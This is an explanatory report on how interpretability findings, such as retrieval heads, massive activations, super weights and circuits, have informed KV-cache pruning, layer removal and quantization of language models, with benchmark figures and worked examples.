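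They used a test known as the needle in a haystack. The researchers hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text, such as a tip that visitors to San Francisco should spend a sunny day in Dolores Park with a sandwich, and ask the model about it. While the model writes its answer, they watch each head. A head scores a hit if the token it attends to most lies in the hidden sentence and is the same token that the model is now writing. Its retrieval score is

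number of hidden tokens the head copied in this way / number of tokens in the hidden sentence.

Wu and colleagues scored each attention head by the share of a sentence's tokens that it copied, so a head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scored 0.9. They averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a *retrieval head* if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads in models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families met this threshold, and between 45 and 73 per cent never copied anything.

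Disabling these heads shows that they cause the behaviour. With the 50 highest-scoring heads disabled, about 5 per cent of the total, every model scored below 50 per cent on the needle test, though the models still wrote fluently. Disabling random heads did much less damage. Disabling Mistral-7B's retrieval heads cut its score on questions about news articles by as much as 23.1 per cent. It also did worse at problems it had to solve in written steps, because it could no longer retrieve information from the question. Its performance barely changed when it answered without written steps, using what it had learned in training.

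A model already has its retrieval heads before anyone trains it to handle long texts or to chat. Llama-2 kept nearly the same heads through that training, so an engineer might need to find them only once for a group of related models. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still describes the needle test as the way to find them.

The work by Wu and colleagues was interpretability in the narrow sense, because they wanted to know how models find information in a long text. They suggested that their findings could also be used to shrink the KV cache.

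### What Huawei took from interpretability

Three months later, a team made up entirely of Huawei researchers presented a method. Huawei is itself under US export controls. *RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a full cache to the heads that search the whole text and a short one to the rest. The team calls this the first interpretability-based criterion for shrinking the cache head by head.

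The method draws on three findings by others:

- **Induction heads.** Olsson and colleagues, most of them at the American laboratory Anthropic, described these in 2022. If a text has mentioned "Dolores Park" and now reads "Dolores", an induction head attends to the earlier "Park" and makes the model more likely to write it again. Tang and colleagues say that this work motivated their algorithm, and they use its explanation of how such heads depend on others.
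- **Retrieval heads.** They cite the study by Wu and colleagues as confirmation that such heads also work in long texts.
- **Attention sinks.** Every shortened cache keeps the first four tokens, as in StreamingLLM.

For most models, RazorAttention works as follows:

1. The software feeds the model about 2,500 random tokens, repeated four times. Random tokens have no meaning to distract the heads, so any that attend to earlier repetitions stand out.
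2. It selects the 14 per cent of heads that behave most like induction heads, and the 1 per cent that most strongly attend to earlier copies of the current token, which Huawei calls echo heads. These keep everything in their cache.
3. Every other head keeps the first four tokens and the most recent fifth of the text, or the latest 4,000 tokens if that is more.
4. The software averages the keys and values it drops into one "compensation token", which counts in the softmax as many times as the number of tokens it replaces.

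With a long text, 15 per cent of the heads cache all of it and the other 85 per cent cache a fifth. This shrinks the total cache to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32 of its full size, a factor of 3.125. The saving is smaller for shorter texts because the 85 per cent cache a larger share of them. At 8,000 tokens they cache half the text, and the factor is only about 1.7.

Some models, such as Baichuan2-13B, subtract from each attention score a penalty that grows with the distance between the tokens. For these models, the researchers use the weights alone to calculate how far back each head can usefully attend, so no test is needed.

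Quality fell only slightly. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, the average score of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B fell from 46.15 to 45.97, and that of Llama-3-8B fell from 35.44 to 34.86. StreamingLLM scored less than half as high as the full cache on all four models tested.

One RazorAttention experiment isolates the contribution of interpretability. The researchers shortened the cache of attention heads to 4,000 tokens and varied which heads they spared. On questions about long documents, the model scored 46.94 per cent when they spared all heads, 45.48 when they spared the retrieval heads, 40.70 when they spared a similar share at random, and 40.81 when they spared none. The gain therefore came entirely from knowing which heads to spare. RazorAttention is *derived* from interpretability, because without the earlier findings it would have no procedure for choosing those heads.

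Tang and colleagues expect a substantial speedup but measured only memory use and accuracy. They ran their tests on Nvidia gaming cards rather than on Huawei's own chips.

### Learning which heads need a full cache

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) divided the heads in the same way but also measured speed. Guangxuan Xiao had led the work on StreamingLLM and was one of the five researchers who described retrieval heads.

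DuoAttention doesn't look at what heads attend to. It computes two versions of each head's output, one with the full cache and one with only the sink and recent tokens, and mixes them:

output = α × full version + (1 − α) × short version

Each α starts at 1. While the model recalls ten random passwords hidden in a long text, the software lowers each α as far as it can without changing the model's internal result much. The model's own weights stay fixed. Heads that still have a high α at the end keep a full cache. The procedure takes a few hours on eight A100 chips.

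How many heads need the full cache depends on the model. In Llama-2-7B, where every head has its own keys and values, 25 per cent were enough. Llama-3-8B shares each set among four heads, and there Xiao and colleagues had to keep 50 per cent of the sets. These are the largest gains they measured on a single A100 with long texts:

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 2.55 times less | 1.67 times less |
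| Decode | 2.18 times faster | 1.50 times faster |
| Prefill | 1.73 times faster | 1.63 times faster |

Quality held up well, including in a larger model. Llama-3-70B scored 47.09 per cent on a programming test with half its cache, compared with 47.85 per cent with the full cache. With StreamingLLM, using the same amount of memory, it scored 5.57 per cent. The paper's most striking figure, 3.3 million tokens on one chip, also relies on storing the model and its cache in fewer bits.

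DuoAttention takes from interpretability research the idea that some heads search the whole text and most don't. But in the team's own comparison, the learned gates found the right heads much more reliably than methods that inspect attention, including RazorAttention's. The procedure for learning the gates comes from earlier work on pruning image-recognition networks. Once engineers know that heads differ, they can do better by measuring the damage from restricting each head than by working out what each head does.

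### Removing whole layers

A layer holds both attention and feed-forward weights, so deleting one saves memory and arithmetic on every token, however short the text. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, a paper led by the Chinese AI company Baichuan, chose layers with a measure called Block Influence:

influence of a layer = 1 − average cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving it

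Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer that leaves every vector's direction unchanged has an influence of 0. The researchers ran sample texts through the model, ranked the layers, and deleted those with the least influence, which were mostly in its middle and later parts.

One reason some layers do almost nothing is a common design choice. Most models give each layer a rescaled copy of a vector but add the layer's correction to the original, which therefore tends to grow. A correction of length 1, added at right angles, turns a vector of length 2 by about 27 degrees but a vector of length 20 by only 3 degrees. *Void in Language Models* (2025) recounts this explanation, called the "Curse of Depth", in which the design makes training stable but may leave deep layers doing almost nothing.

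When Men and colleagues deleted about a quarter of their models' parameters, the models kept 85 to 92 per cent of their average score over 13 tests. But the results differed greatly between two of the tests, MMLU and XSum. In MMLU, the model picks one of four answers, so guessing gives 25 per cent. In XSum, it writes a one-sentence summary of a news article.

| Model | MMLU, full | MMLU, pruned | XSum, full | XSum, pruned |
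| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.39 | 43.96 | 19.40 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.00 | 54.69 | 23.45 | 17.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 53.87 | 45.77 | 20.82 | 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 59.50 | 52.11 | 25.02 | 15.14 |

The two smaller models could still choose answers but could hardly write a summary. Sometimes the ability to choose answers suffers more. LaCo, which merges layers instead of deleting them, kept Llama-2-7B's summary score at 15.64 but reduced its MMLU score to 26.45, which is close to guessing.

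The speedup was again smaller than the share of the model removed. A compressed version of Llama-2-7B with 27 of its 32 layers ran 1.10 times as fast as the full model.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, went further. They looked for a block of consecutive layers to delete, choosing the one whose input and output were closest in angle:

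distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

A cosine similarity of 0.95, for example, gives a distance of about 0.10. After deleting the block, they "healed" the model with a little extra training. As they deleted more layers, MMLU scores stayed nearly flat, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came once they had deleted 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in the Llama-2 family, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen family.

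Gromov and colleagues wanted to find out where a model stores knowledge, and they expected this result partly because of interpretability research. A technique called the logit lens reads off which token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, and these predictions change slowly in the later layers. Interpretability therefore motivated their method, but deleting the deepest layers except the very last, and then healing the model, worked almost as well as using measurements to choose which layers to delete.

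### What multiple-choice tests miss

In the same paper, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers store knowledge while the later ones are needed for reasoning.

Pruning also impairs a model's ability to write an answer more than its ability to choose one. A model choosing an answer only has to rank the right option above three others, but a model writing a 200-token solution must avoid a serious mistake at every token. If pruning raises the chance of such a mistake from 0.1 to 1 per cent per token, the share of solutions without one falls from 82 to 13 per cent.

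More recent studies confirm that pruning harms written answers more than multiple-choice results. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) removed either the attention part or the feed-forward part from eight layers of Mistral-7B. In both cases, multiple-choice results stayed close to the original model's, but performance on written answers collapsed. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) followed individual questions that a model could answer both in writing and as multiple choice before pruning. Afterwards, the model often still picked the right answer from a list but no longer produced it unaided.

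*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that deleting a single layer sometimes sharply reduced a model's scores in mathematics and programming, though summaries remained largely stable. The critical layers differed between models and tasks. Kim and colleagues, cited in a study of vision models, *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), found that which layers of Llama and Qwen models look redundant also depends substantially on the objective used to measure redundancy.

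Even so, models may use their layers inefficiently. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the layers in the second half depend little on one another's results, and a deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse in Qwen2.5 models of various sizes, whatever their training or task. But nearly all layers still contribute to the model's next token, so the output can depend on a layer even if that layer is inefficient.

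Interpretability can help detect this kind of damage. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model in which earlier researchers had identified 26 heads that work together on one task. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Before pruning, the model rated the right name as more likely in 94.8 per cent of cases.

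When the researchers removed the half of all heads with the smallest weights, they also removed the heads that produce the answer, and the model could only guess. Removing 30 per cent of the feed-forward units left all 26 of those heads in place, but the model then chose the right name only 17.7 per cent of the time. One of the heads that normally copy the right name put 65 per cent of its attention on the wrong name, because the information that guided it had been in the deleted units.

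Perplexity can rank damaged models in the wrong order. It was better (74.6) for the model that systematically chose the wrong name than for one that had lost random heads and did less badly on the task (140.1). This matters more when the damage is slight enough that someone might release the model. Here, both models were clearly too damaged to release, since the unpruned model's perplexity was 11.5. The experiment also used a very small model with no healing.

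### Rebuilding heads and discarding tokens

Pruning assumes that a part contributes little, but a part can also be redundant because its contribution can be calculated from other parts. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear formula can reconstruct one head's keys, queries and values from those of a few others. A formula using five other heads accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the keys on ordinary web text. In an untrained model, heads can barely be predicted from one another, so the regularity comes from training.

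The researchers then stored only half the heads' keys and values and rebuilt the others when needed. This halved the cache, but average accuracy over five tests fell by 4.5 percentage points for Falcon3-10B, 5.5 for Qwen3-32B and 9.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the formulas used for rebuilding were fitted on mathematics problems, Llama's score on a programming test fell from 58 to 20 per cent. Rebuilding keys reduced accuracy less than rebuilding values. On mathematics, the loss was about 2 points for half the keys and 4.3 for half the values. But keys make up only half the cache, so rebuilding half of them saves a quarter of it.

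The best recent results come from choosing which tokens to keep within each head. *KVzap* (Jégou and Jeblick, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, builds on an earlier one called KVzip. KVzip has the model read a prompt and then repeat it, scores each token's cache entry by how much attention the head pays to it during the repetition, and discards the entries with low scores. This works well but is slow, and it can't be used while the model is writing. KVzap instead uses a very small network for each layer, trained to predict KVzip's scores from the token's vector. It drops every entry whose predicted score falls below a threshold, except those for the latest 128 tokens, so it shrinks the cache more for repetitive passages than for dense ones.

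KVzap reduced the cache by a factor of two to four with very little loss of accuracy, and by 2.7 to 3.5 on average in the three models tested. With 74 per cent of its cache removed, Qwen3-8B scored 95.09 instead of 95.32 on a 4,000-token version of RULER, the test of long-text skills. KVzap did not harm reasoning either. Given four attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved one more with KVzap than with a full cache, which is no real difference. On RULER, KVzap did better than 15 other methods, including DuoAttention. It probably beat DuoAttention because DuoAttention gives a head the same kind of cache whatever the text, while KVzap decides token by token.

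Shrinking the cache to a third of its size could greatly help an operator short of memory. In the earlier example, an H200 had room for two users with texts of 100,000 tokens, each with a cache of 24.6 gigabytes. With caches of 8.2 gigabytes, it would have room for seven. Reading the model and all seven caches would take about 29 milliseconds, compared with 27 for the model and two full-size caches, so the chip's total output would more than triple.

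Jégou and Jeblick did not test whether real software can achieve this. After pruning, each head has a cache of a different length, which complicates how chips store and read it. KVzap also draws little on interpretability research, because it measures which entries a model uses without depending on any account of what the heads do.

### Why operators rarely prune the cache

Interpretability researchers regard efficiency as an important use of their work. A survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, makes it one of three main areas of application, next to alignment and capability. Operators have been slower to take it up. According to Jégou and Jeblick, researchers had proposed dozens of ways to prune the KV cache by January 2026, and none was part of vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, the main programs for serving models. (StreamingLLM may be a partial exception,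 since NVIDIA had added it to its software two years before.)

They blame the trade-off between speed and accuracy. A practical method must take almost no time to run, work in both prefill and decode, be compatible with the fast attention code that operators already use, and do little harm on any task. Most methods fail at least one of these conditions. The last condition is especially hard for a company with many kinds of customers to meet, because it can't know in advance which discarded tokens they will ask about.

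A second reason is that developers have already made the cache smaller. Sharing keys and values between heads reduces it by a factor of 4 in Llama 3, 12 in GLM-4.5 and 16 in Qwen3-235B. Models adapt to this sharing during training, and it needs no special handling afterwards.

They also reduce how much head-based pruning can save. RazorAttention must keep a full cache for a whole group if even one head in it searches the text. Suppose 15 per cent of heads do, scattered at random. In groups of four, 48 per cent of the groups would contain at least one such head, and the cache would shrink by a factor of 1.7, instead of 3.1 if heads did not share a cache. The factor would be 1.3 in groups of eight and 1.06 in groups of sixteen. Real models may have these heads concentrated in fewer groups, which would help. But DuoAttention needs to keep half the cache in Llama-3-8B, which groups its heads,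 compared with a quarter in Llama-2-7B, and this is consistent with grouping reducing the savings.

Longer training may also reduce the redundancy. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B both trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 tokens per parameter for the small model and 29 for the large one. Gromov and colleagues found that the larger Llama-2 models tolerated pruning better, and suggest that small models leave fewer parameters idle because they train on more tokens per parameter. Their other explanation is that a model with 80 layers can spare more of them than one with 32.

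Training seems to create some kinds of redundancy even if it reduces others. Michel and colleagues found that heads are about equally important at the start of training, and that dispensable ones appear only later. In OLMo-2, an open model, the heads' keys also kept growing more similar throughout training, up to about 4 trillion tokens. Nobody has yet separated the effect of longer training from that of a model's size and design.

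Shared caches are less of a problem for methods that discard individual tokens. The three models in KVzap's tests all share keys and values between heads, in groups of four or eight, and their caches still shrank about threefold. Jégou and Jeblick had not tested KVzap on models that attend to only part of their cache, such as DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's later V4 models also compress the cache, so some of the entries KVzap would discard may already be gone.

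## Does knowing a model's internals allow smaller numbers?

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Unlike pruning, it doesn't remove any parts of the model, so it can save memory even in a model that needs all its parts. Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers, and storing those in 4 bits takes a quarter of the memory. The main obstacle is a few extreme values, and researchers now know a lot about where they come from.

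### What one large value does to the others

A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. A simple scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, and gives each group of values a shared step size:

step = largest absolute value in the group / 7

stored number = value / step, rounded to the nearest whole number

To get an approximate value back, the software multiplies the stored number by the step.

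Suppose a group has eight values, seven of them between −1 and 1, and the eighth is 100. The step is 100 / 7 = 14.3, so every value smaller than about 7 rounds to zero. If the software instead stores the 100 separately in 16 bits, the step for the other seven is 1 / 7 = 0.143, and they come back nearly intact:

| | | | | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 100 |
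| One shared step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 stored separately | 0.43 | −0.71 | 1.0 | 0.57 | −0.86 | 0.14 | −0.29 | 100 |

Even with 8 bits for the whole group, the step is 100 / 127 = 0.79, so each of the small values is still rounded to −0.79, 0 or 0.79.

Engineers can limit the loss of precision by making the groups smaller, since an extreme value only affects its own group. But each group needs its own step size. Storing a 16-bit step size for every 64 values adds a quarter of a bit per value, and smaller groups add more.

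### Why bits matter when chips are scarce

A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than two H200s can hold. At 4 bits, it takes up 87.5 gigabytes and fits on one. Decoding is also faster because the chip has fewer bytes to read for each token. Older chips that can't do 4-bit arithmetic still get both benefits, since software can expand the numbers after the chip has read them.

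Chips with 4-bit arithmetic units also gain speed. The US performance score multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip just under a threshold can be designed to do twice as many operations per second in 4 bits as in 8 without exceeding it.

### Where the extreme values come from

In 2022, engineers could round the numbers in models of a few billion parameters to 8 bits without much harm, but larger models became much worse. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that plain 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 15.91 to 16.55 in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In one with 13 billion, it rose from 12.45 to 19.08, which made that model worse than a rounded model half its size.

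To find out why, they examined the vectors that pass from layer to layer. A few positions in these vectors held values up to 20 times as large as those in other positions, and they called these positions *outlier features*. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a single text produced about 150,000 of these large values, all in the same six positions. Setting those positions to zero made perplexity 600 to 1,000 per cent worse, while doing the same to random positions made it about 0.1 per cent worse.

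In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues set out to understand how models work and found values that were far larger and far rarer. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are *massive activations*. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. Massive activations always appeared in positions 1,415 and 2,533 of the vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

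When the researchers set the four values to zero, the model's average score on five tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. When they replaced the values with their averages over many texts, the score was 68.94 per cent. So massive activations carry no information about the particular text being processed, but the model needs them to perform well. They act as constants that the model has learned to store on unimportant tokens.

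Massive activations also help to create attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Sun and colleagues then trained models with an extra learned key and value in their attention to supply the constant directly, and no massive activations formed. Outlier features seem to be a different phenomenon, since none of them shares a position with a massive activation in Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

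Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations back to individual parameters using a single prompt. In each layer, they looked for spikes in the input and output of the second matrix of the feed-forward part. The input spike identifies a column of the matrix, and the output spike identifies a row. The weight at that row and column is the *super weight*, which multiplies an already large input into an enormous output. The models they examined had between one and six super weights.

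The two papers' findings agree closely. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight that Yu and colleagues list writes to position 2,533, one of the two positions where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. In Llama-2-13B, both papers identify position 4,743.

Removing one super weight from the original Llama-7B cut its average score on seven tests from 70.11 to 35.14 per cent and raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead left the score at 69.22. After the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent, but without the super weight the most likely next word was "the", at 9 per cent. Restoring the massive activation by hand recovered only about two fifths of the lost score, so the weight must have other effects.

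A later test by Amazon researchers shows that size alone doesn't identify these weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. They also zeroed weights chosen for their size in five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but they didn't search the second five models for spikes, so they may have removed the wrong weights.

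They also tried to adapt a model to a new task by training only its largest weights, which would have taken very few computing resources. Accuracy fell to chance, but it improved when they trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same matrices. This suggests that the weights a model can't do without are bad ones to adjust on their own.

### LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant

Dettmers and colleagues used their finding to design a method called LLM.int8(). It picks out every position of the vector that contains a value of 6 or more and does that part of the multiplication in 16 bits. The other 99.9 per cent of the values go through in 8 bits. This restored the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity to 12.45 and made BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, 1.96 times smaller. However, splitting each multiplication in two takes time. The method sped up the largest multiplications,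 but whole models mostly ran slower than in 16 bits, according to Guangxuan Xiao's 2024 master's thesis, *Efficient Deployment Algorithms for Large Language Models*.

The thesis also describes SmoothQuant, which avoids the split. In the models Xiao studied, the extreme values were in the activations (the numbers that flow through the model), while the weights were all of similar size and easy to round. SmoothQuant shifts some of the difficulty from one to the other. For each position *j* in the vector, it computes a factor from sample texts:

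*s<sub>j</sub>* = (largest activation in position *j*)^α / (largest weight that multiplies position *j*)^(1 − α)

It then divides the activations in that position by *s<sub>j</sub>* and multiplies the corresponding weights by *s<sub>j</sub>*. The product stays the same, because (*x* / *s*) × (*s* × *w*) = *x* × *w*.

Suppose that one position has activations of up to 100, that all the others stay below 1, and that no weight exceeds 1. With α = 0.5, the factor for the extreme position is √100 / √1 = 10. Dividing its activations by 10 and multiplying its weights by 10 means that both now reach 10. The step for rounding the activations is a tenth of what it was. The weights are harder to round than before, but they were easy enough to round that this is acceptable. Engineers make these changes before they deploy the model, so the method adds no computation at run time.

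With both weights and activations in 8 bits, models ran up to 1.56 times as fast as in 16 bits and used about half the memory, and their accuracy hardly changed. A model with 530 billion parameters fit on one server and ran at a similar speed with half the usual number of chips.

Both methods produce real savings, and both depend on knowing that a few positions hold the extreme values. That is a finding about a model's internals, but engineers made it while working out why rounding failed, so the methods count as products of interpretability only in the broad sense.

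The research on super weights came too late to inspire these methods, but it helps to explain them. Yu and colleagues rounded everything to 8 bits except one massive activation, which they put back afterwards. In three Llama models, this gave 71 to 83 per cent of SmoothQuant's improvement over plain rounding. That improvement was small, since Llama-7B had a perplexity of 5.68 in 16 bits, 5.83 with plain rounding and 5.71 with SmoothQuant. On Mistral-7B, protecting the one value recovered at most a quarter of the loss from rounding. They also examined two established weight-rounding methods, AWQ and SqueezeLLM, and found that both already protected Llama-7B's super weight. AWQ scaled it up twelvefold, and SqueezeLLM kept it in 16 bits. The designers had chosen these treatments by measuring errors, without knowing that super weights existed.

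### Protecting tokens, layers and circuits

Some researchers have since put a fixed prefix in front of every text so that the extreme values gather there, making the user's own tokens easier to round. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) identifies the computations that give certain tokens such large vectors and uses this explanation to improve quantization.

Other methods give some layers more bits than others. Zhang and colleagues' survey of interpretability's uses describes SensiBoost and KurtBoost, which look for layers with sensitive activations or an unusual spread of weights, and LSAQ, which translates each layer's vectors into words and compares the results. For mixture-of-experts models, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are disproportionately important, and the survey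 notes that removing them is catastrophic.

The method with the most explicit debt to interpretability protects circuits, which are sets of components that work together on a task. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, call it TaCQ. (The lead researcher is Hanqi Xiao, not Guangxuan Xiao.) Interpretability researchers often find circuits by running a model on a normal input and a corrupted one. They multiply the change in each component by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error responds to that component. TaCQ keeps the input the same and corrupts the weights instead, by rounding them:

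1. The software rounds all the weights and records how far each one moves.
2. It runs the original model on examples of the task and computes the gradient for every weight.
3. It gives each weight a score: |weight| × |gradient| × |rounded weight − weight|.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring weights, usually about 0.35 per cent of them, in 16 bits. It rounds the rest with GPTQ, a standard method that adjusts the remaining weights to offset each rounding error.

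The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent. In 16 bits the model scored 66.5.

| Method | About 3 bits | About 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTQ alone | 56.3 | 26.8 |
| SliM-LLM | 62.0 | 34.8 |
| TaCQ | 63.3 | 49.2 |

GPTQ is the only method here that gives no weights special treatment, so it comes closest to ignoring the model's internals. TaCQ beat it by 7 points at 3 bits and by 22 points at 2 bits. SliM-LLM also ranks weights by importance, but without using ideas from circuit research. TaCQ beat it by 1.3 points at 3 bits and by 14 points at 2 bits.

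The large gains at 2 bits have limited practical use, because anyone with a choice would avoid a model that has lost 17 points. GPTQ with 3 bits scores higher than TaCQ with 2. It is fairer to compare how many bits each method needs for the same quality. GPTQ scored 63.0 with 4 bits per weight, and TaCQ scored 63.3 with an average of 3.12. Knowing which weights to protect therefore saved about 22 per cent of the memory for weights. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, TaCQ with 3.12 bits did slightly better than GPTQ with 4.

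This saving depends partly on knowing the task in advance. The TaCQ researchers chose the weights using examples of the tests the model would face. When they used Wikipedia text instead, accuracy on MMLU's humanities questions fell from 60.2 to 56.5 per cent at 3 bits, and from 48.0 to 31.2 per cent at 2 bits. A company whose customers ask about everything can't prepare for each task in this way. Storing the chosen weights separately also slows chips down. Yu and colleagues point out that even hundreds of thousands of such weights cause a considerable slowdown, and 0.35 per cent of a model with 8 billion parameters is 28 million weights.

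How much of the gain is due to interpretability is also debatable. Xiao and colleagues tried choosing weights with simpler scores than their own. At 2 bits, weight size gave 33.0 per cent on MMLU, gradient gave 42.7, and weight times gradient gave 47.9, compared with 49.2 for the full score. Multiplying a gradient by a change is a textbook way to estimate the change's effect, and in 2019 engineers were already using gradients to choose which attention heads to prune. TaCQ borrows a measuring technique from circuit research but uses no findings about particular circuits, so it is better described as motivated by interpretability than derived from it.

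### Training with rounded numbers

A developer who controls the training can let the model adapt to rounding. In quantization-aware training, the software rounds numbers during training just as it will when the model is in use. The rounding error affects the model's predictions, so training adjusts the weights to compensate. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the software usually computes gradients as if the numbers hadn't been rounded. The developer doesn't have to find out which weights or tokens are sensitive to rounding. The purest form of this approach trains the model in low precision from the start.

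DeepSeek took a more limited approach with the KV cache of V4.1-Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company began rounding the main cache to 4 bits only in post-training, the stage after the long initial training on text and images. It kept the separate cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because that cache proved sensitive to rounding.

Each number in the main cache has one bit for its sign, two for an exponent and one for a fraction, so it can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale. That makes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per number, compared with 8 in DeepSeek-V4, so the main cache shrinks by nearly half. (The rest of the new model's cache reduction comes from changes to its architecture.)

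NVIDIA's version of this format adds a second scale for the whole set of numbers, in case some are extremely large. DeepSeek left it out, because values in this cache can't get that large. Before the model stores an entry, which consists of 512 numbers, it normalizes them, dividing them all by the same amount so that their squares average 1. The squares therefore add up to 512. Even if one number accounted for the entire sum, it could be no larger than

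√512 ≈ 22.6.

Normalization also multiplies each number by a learned weight, but the largest weight is about 1. Encoding a token's position rotates the entry without changing its length, so the limit still holds. The largest value DeepSeek saw during training was around 10, well below the format's maximum of 448 × 6 = 2,688.

A value of 10 is still large next to typical values of about 1, but the format can handle both. If 10 is stored as 6, the scale is 10 / 6 = 1.67. A value of 1 then becomes 0.6, rounds to 0.5 and comes back as 0.83, whereas in the example with eight values it came back as zero. The worst error is also confined to one group of 16 values.

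DeepSeek found that leaving out the second scale caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and that 4-bit caching as a whole caused only a marginal loss. Its engineers had to check the range of the values and notice that one cache was more sensitive than the other, as any competent team would, but they didn't need to know what any head or circuit does. The software expands the numbers before using them, so the format also works on chips without 4-bit arithmetic.

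This result doesn't show that training works better than protection in general, because DeepSeek rounded a cache and TaCQ rounds weights. Quantization-aware training also requires a training run, while TaCQ needs only a finished model and some examples. Methods that depend on a model's internals are therefore most useful to people running a model that somebody else trained. A laboratory building its own model can usually train it to tolerate the rounding.

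### Does compression hurt large models more?

Most of the detailed work on extreme values and circuits used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and leading models are many times larger. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, November 2026) gives a reason to doubt that results from small models carry over to larger ones.

The researchers used sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink, in which the model must retrieve the right name from earlier in the text. In six Pythia models, they rounded the weights of some retrieval heads to 4 bits and left everything else in full precision. They then measured how much the rounding reduced those heads' contribution to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and how much it reduced the whole model's lead. In the model with 410 million parameters, the whole model's loss was 55 per cent of the heads' loss. In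 the model with 12 billion parameters it was 91 per cent, though the rise in between was uneven. The OPT family of models showed the same overall trend.

Small models seem to compensate better for the damage. Some heads normally suppress the name that the model is about to predict, and they suppress it less when the retrieval heads weaken. This suppression amounts to about 25 per cent of the right name's lead at 410 million parameters but only about 5 per cent at 12 billion, so easing it can recover more in the smaller model. When the researchers switched retrieval heads off completely, other heads made up for about 80 per cent of the remaining damage in the smallest model and 9 per cent in the largest.

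The paper's subtitle, "Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale", goes further than this evidence supports. The experiment measured the share of the damage that reaches the output, but the total harm also depends on how much damage rounding does to begin with. For a fair comparison, Gupta and colleagues tried to damage every model's heads by the same amount. In two of the middle-sized models, they couldn't reach that amount with 4-bit rounding, even after rounding 170 heads in one of them. They also tested only one, very simple task.

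There is evidence on the other side too. In 2022, plain 8-bit rounding harmed larger models more than smaller ones, but once LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant dealt with the outliers, models with 175 billion parameters or more lost almost no performance. Removing layers also harmed larger Llama-2 models less than smaller ones. V4.1-Flash, which uses a 4-bit cache, has 552 billion parameters in its main network.

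The finding makes it riskier to choose a compression method by testing it on small models, as a laboratory short of chips would like to do. A small model may pass because its other parts compensate for the damage, while a large one may lose a particular skill without the loss showing in its average score. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Duan in which rounding a Google model to 7 bits degraded 18.7 per cent of the internal features it was using, even though perplexity improved. Scores can also fall slightly. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding parts of two image-reading models to 4 bits lowered their scores on standard tests by about 2 to 3 points, but substantially changed which of their less important components they relied on.

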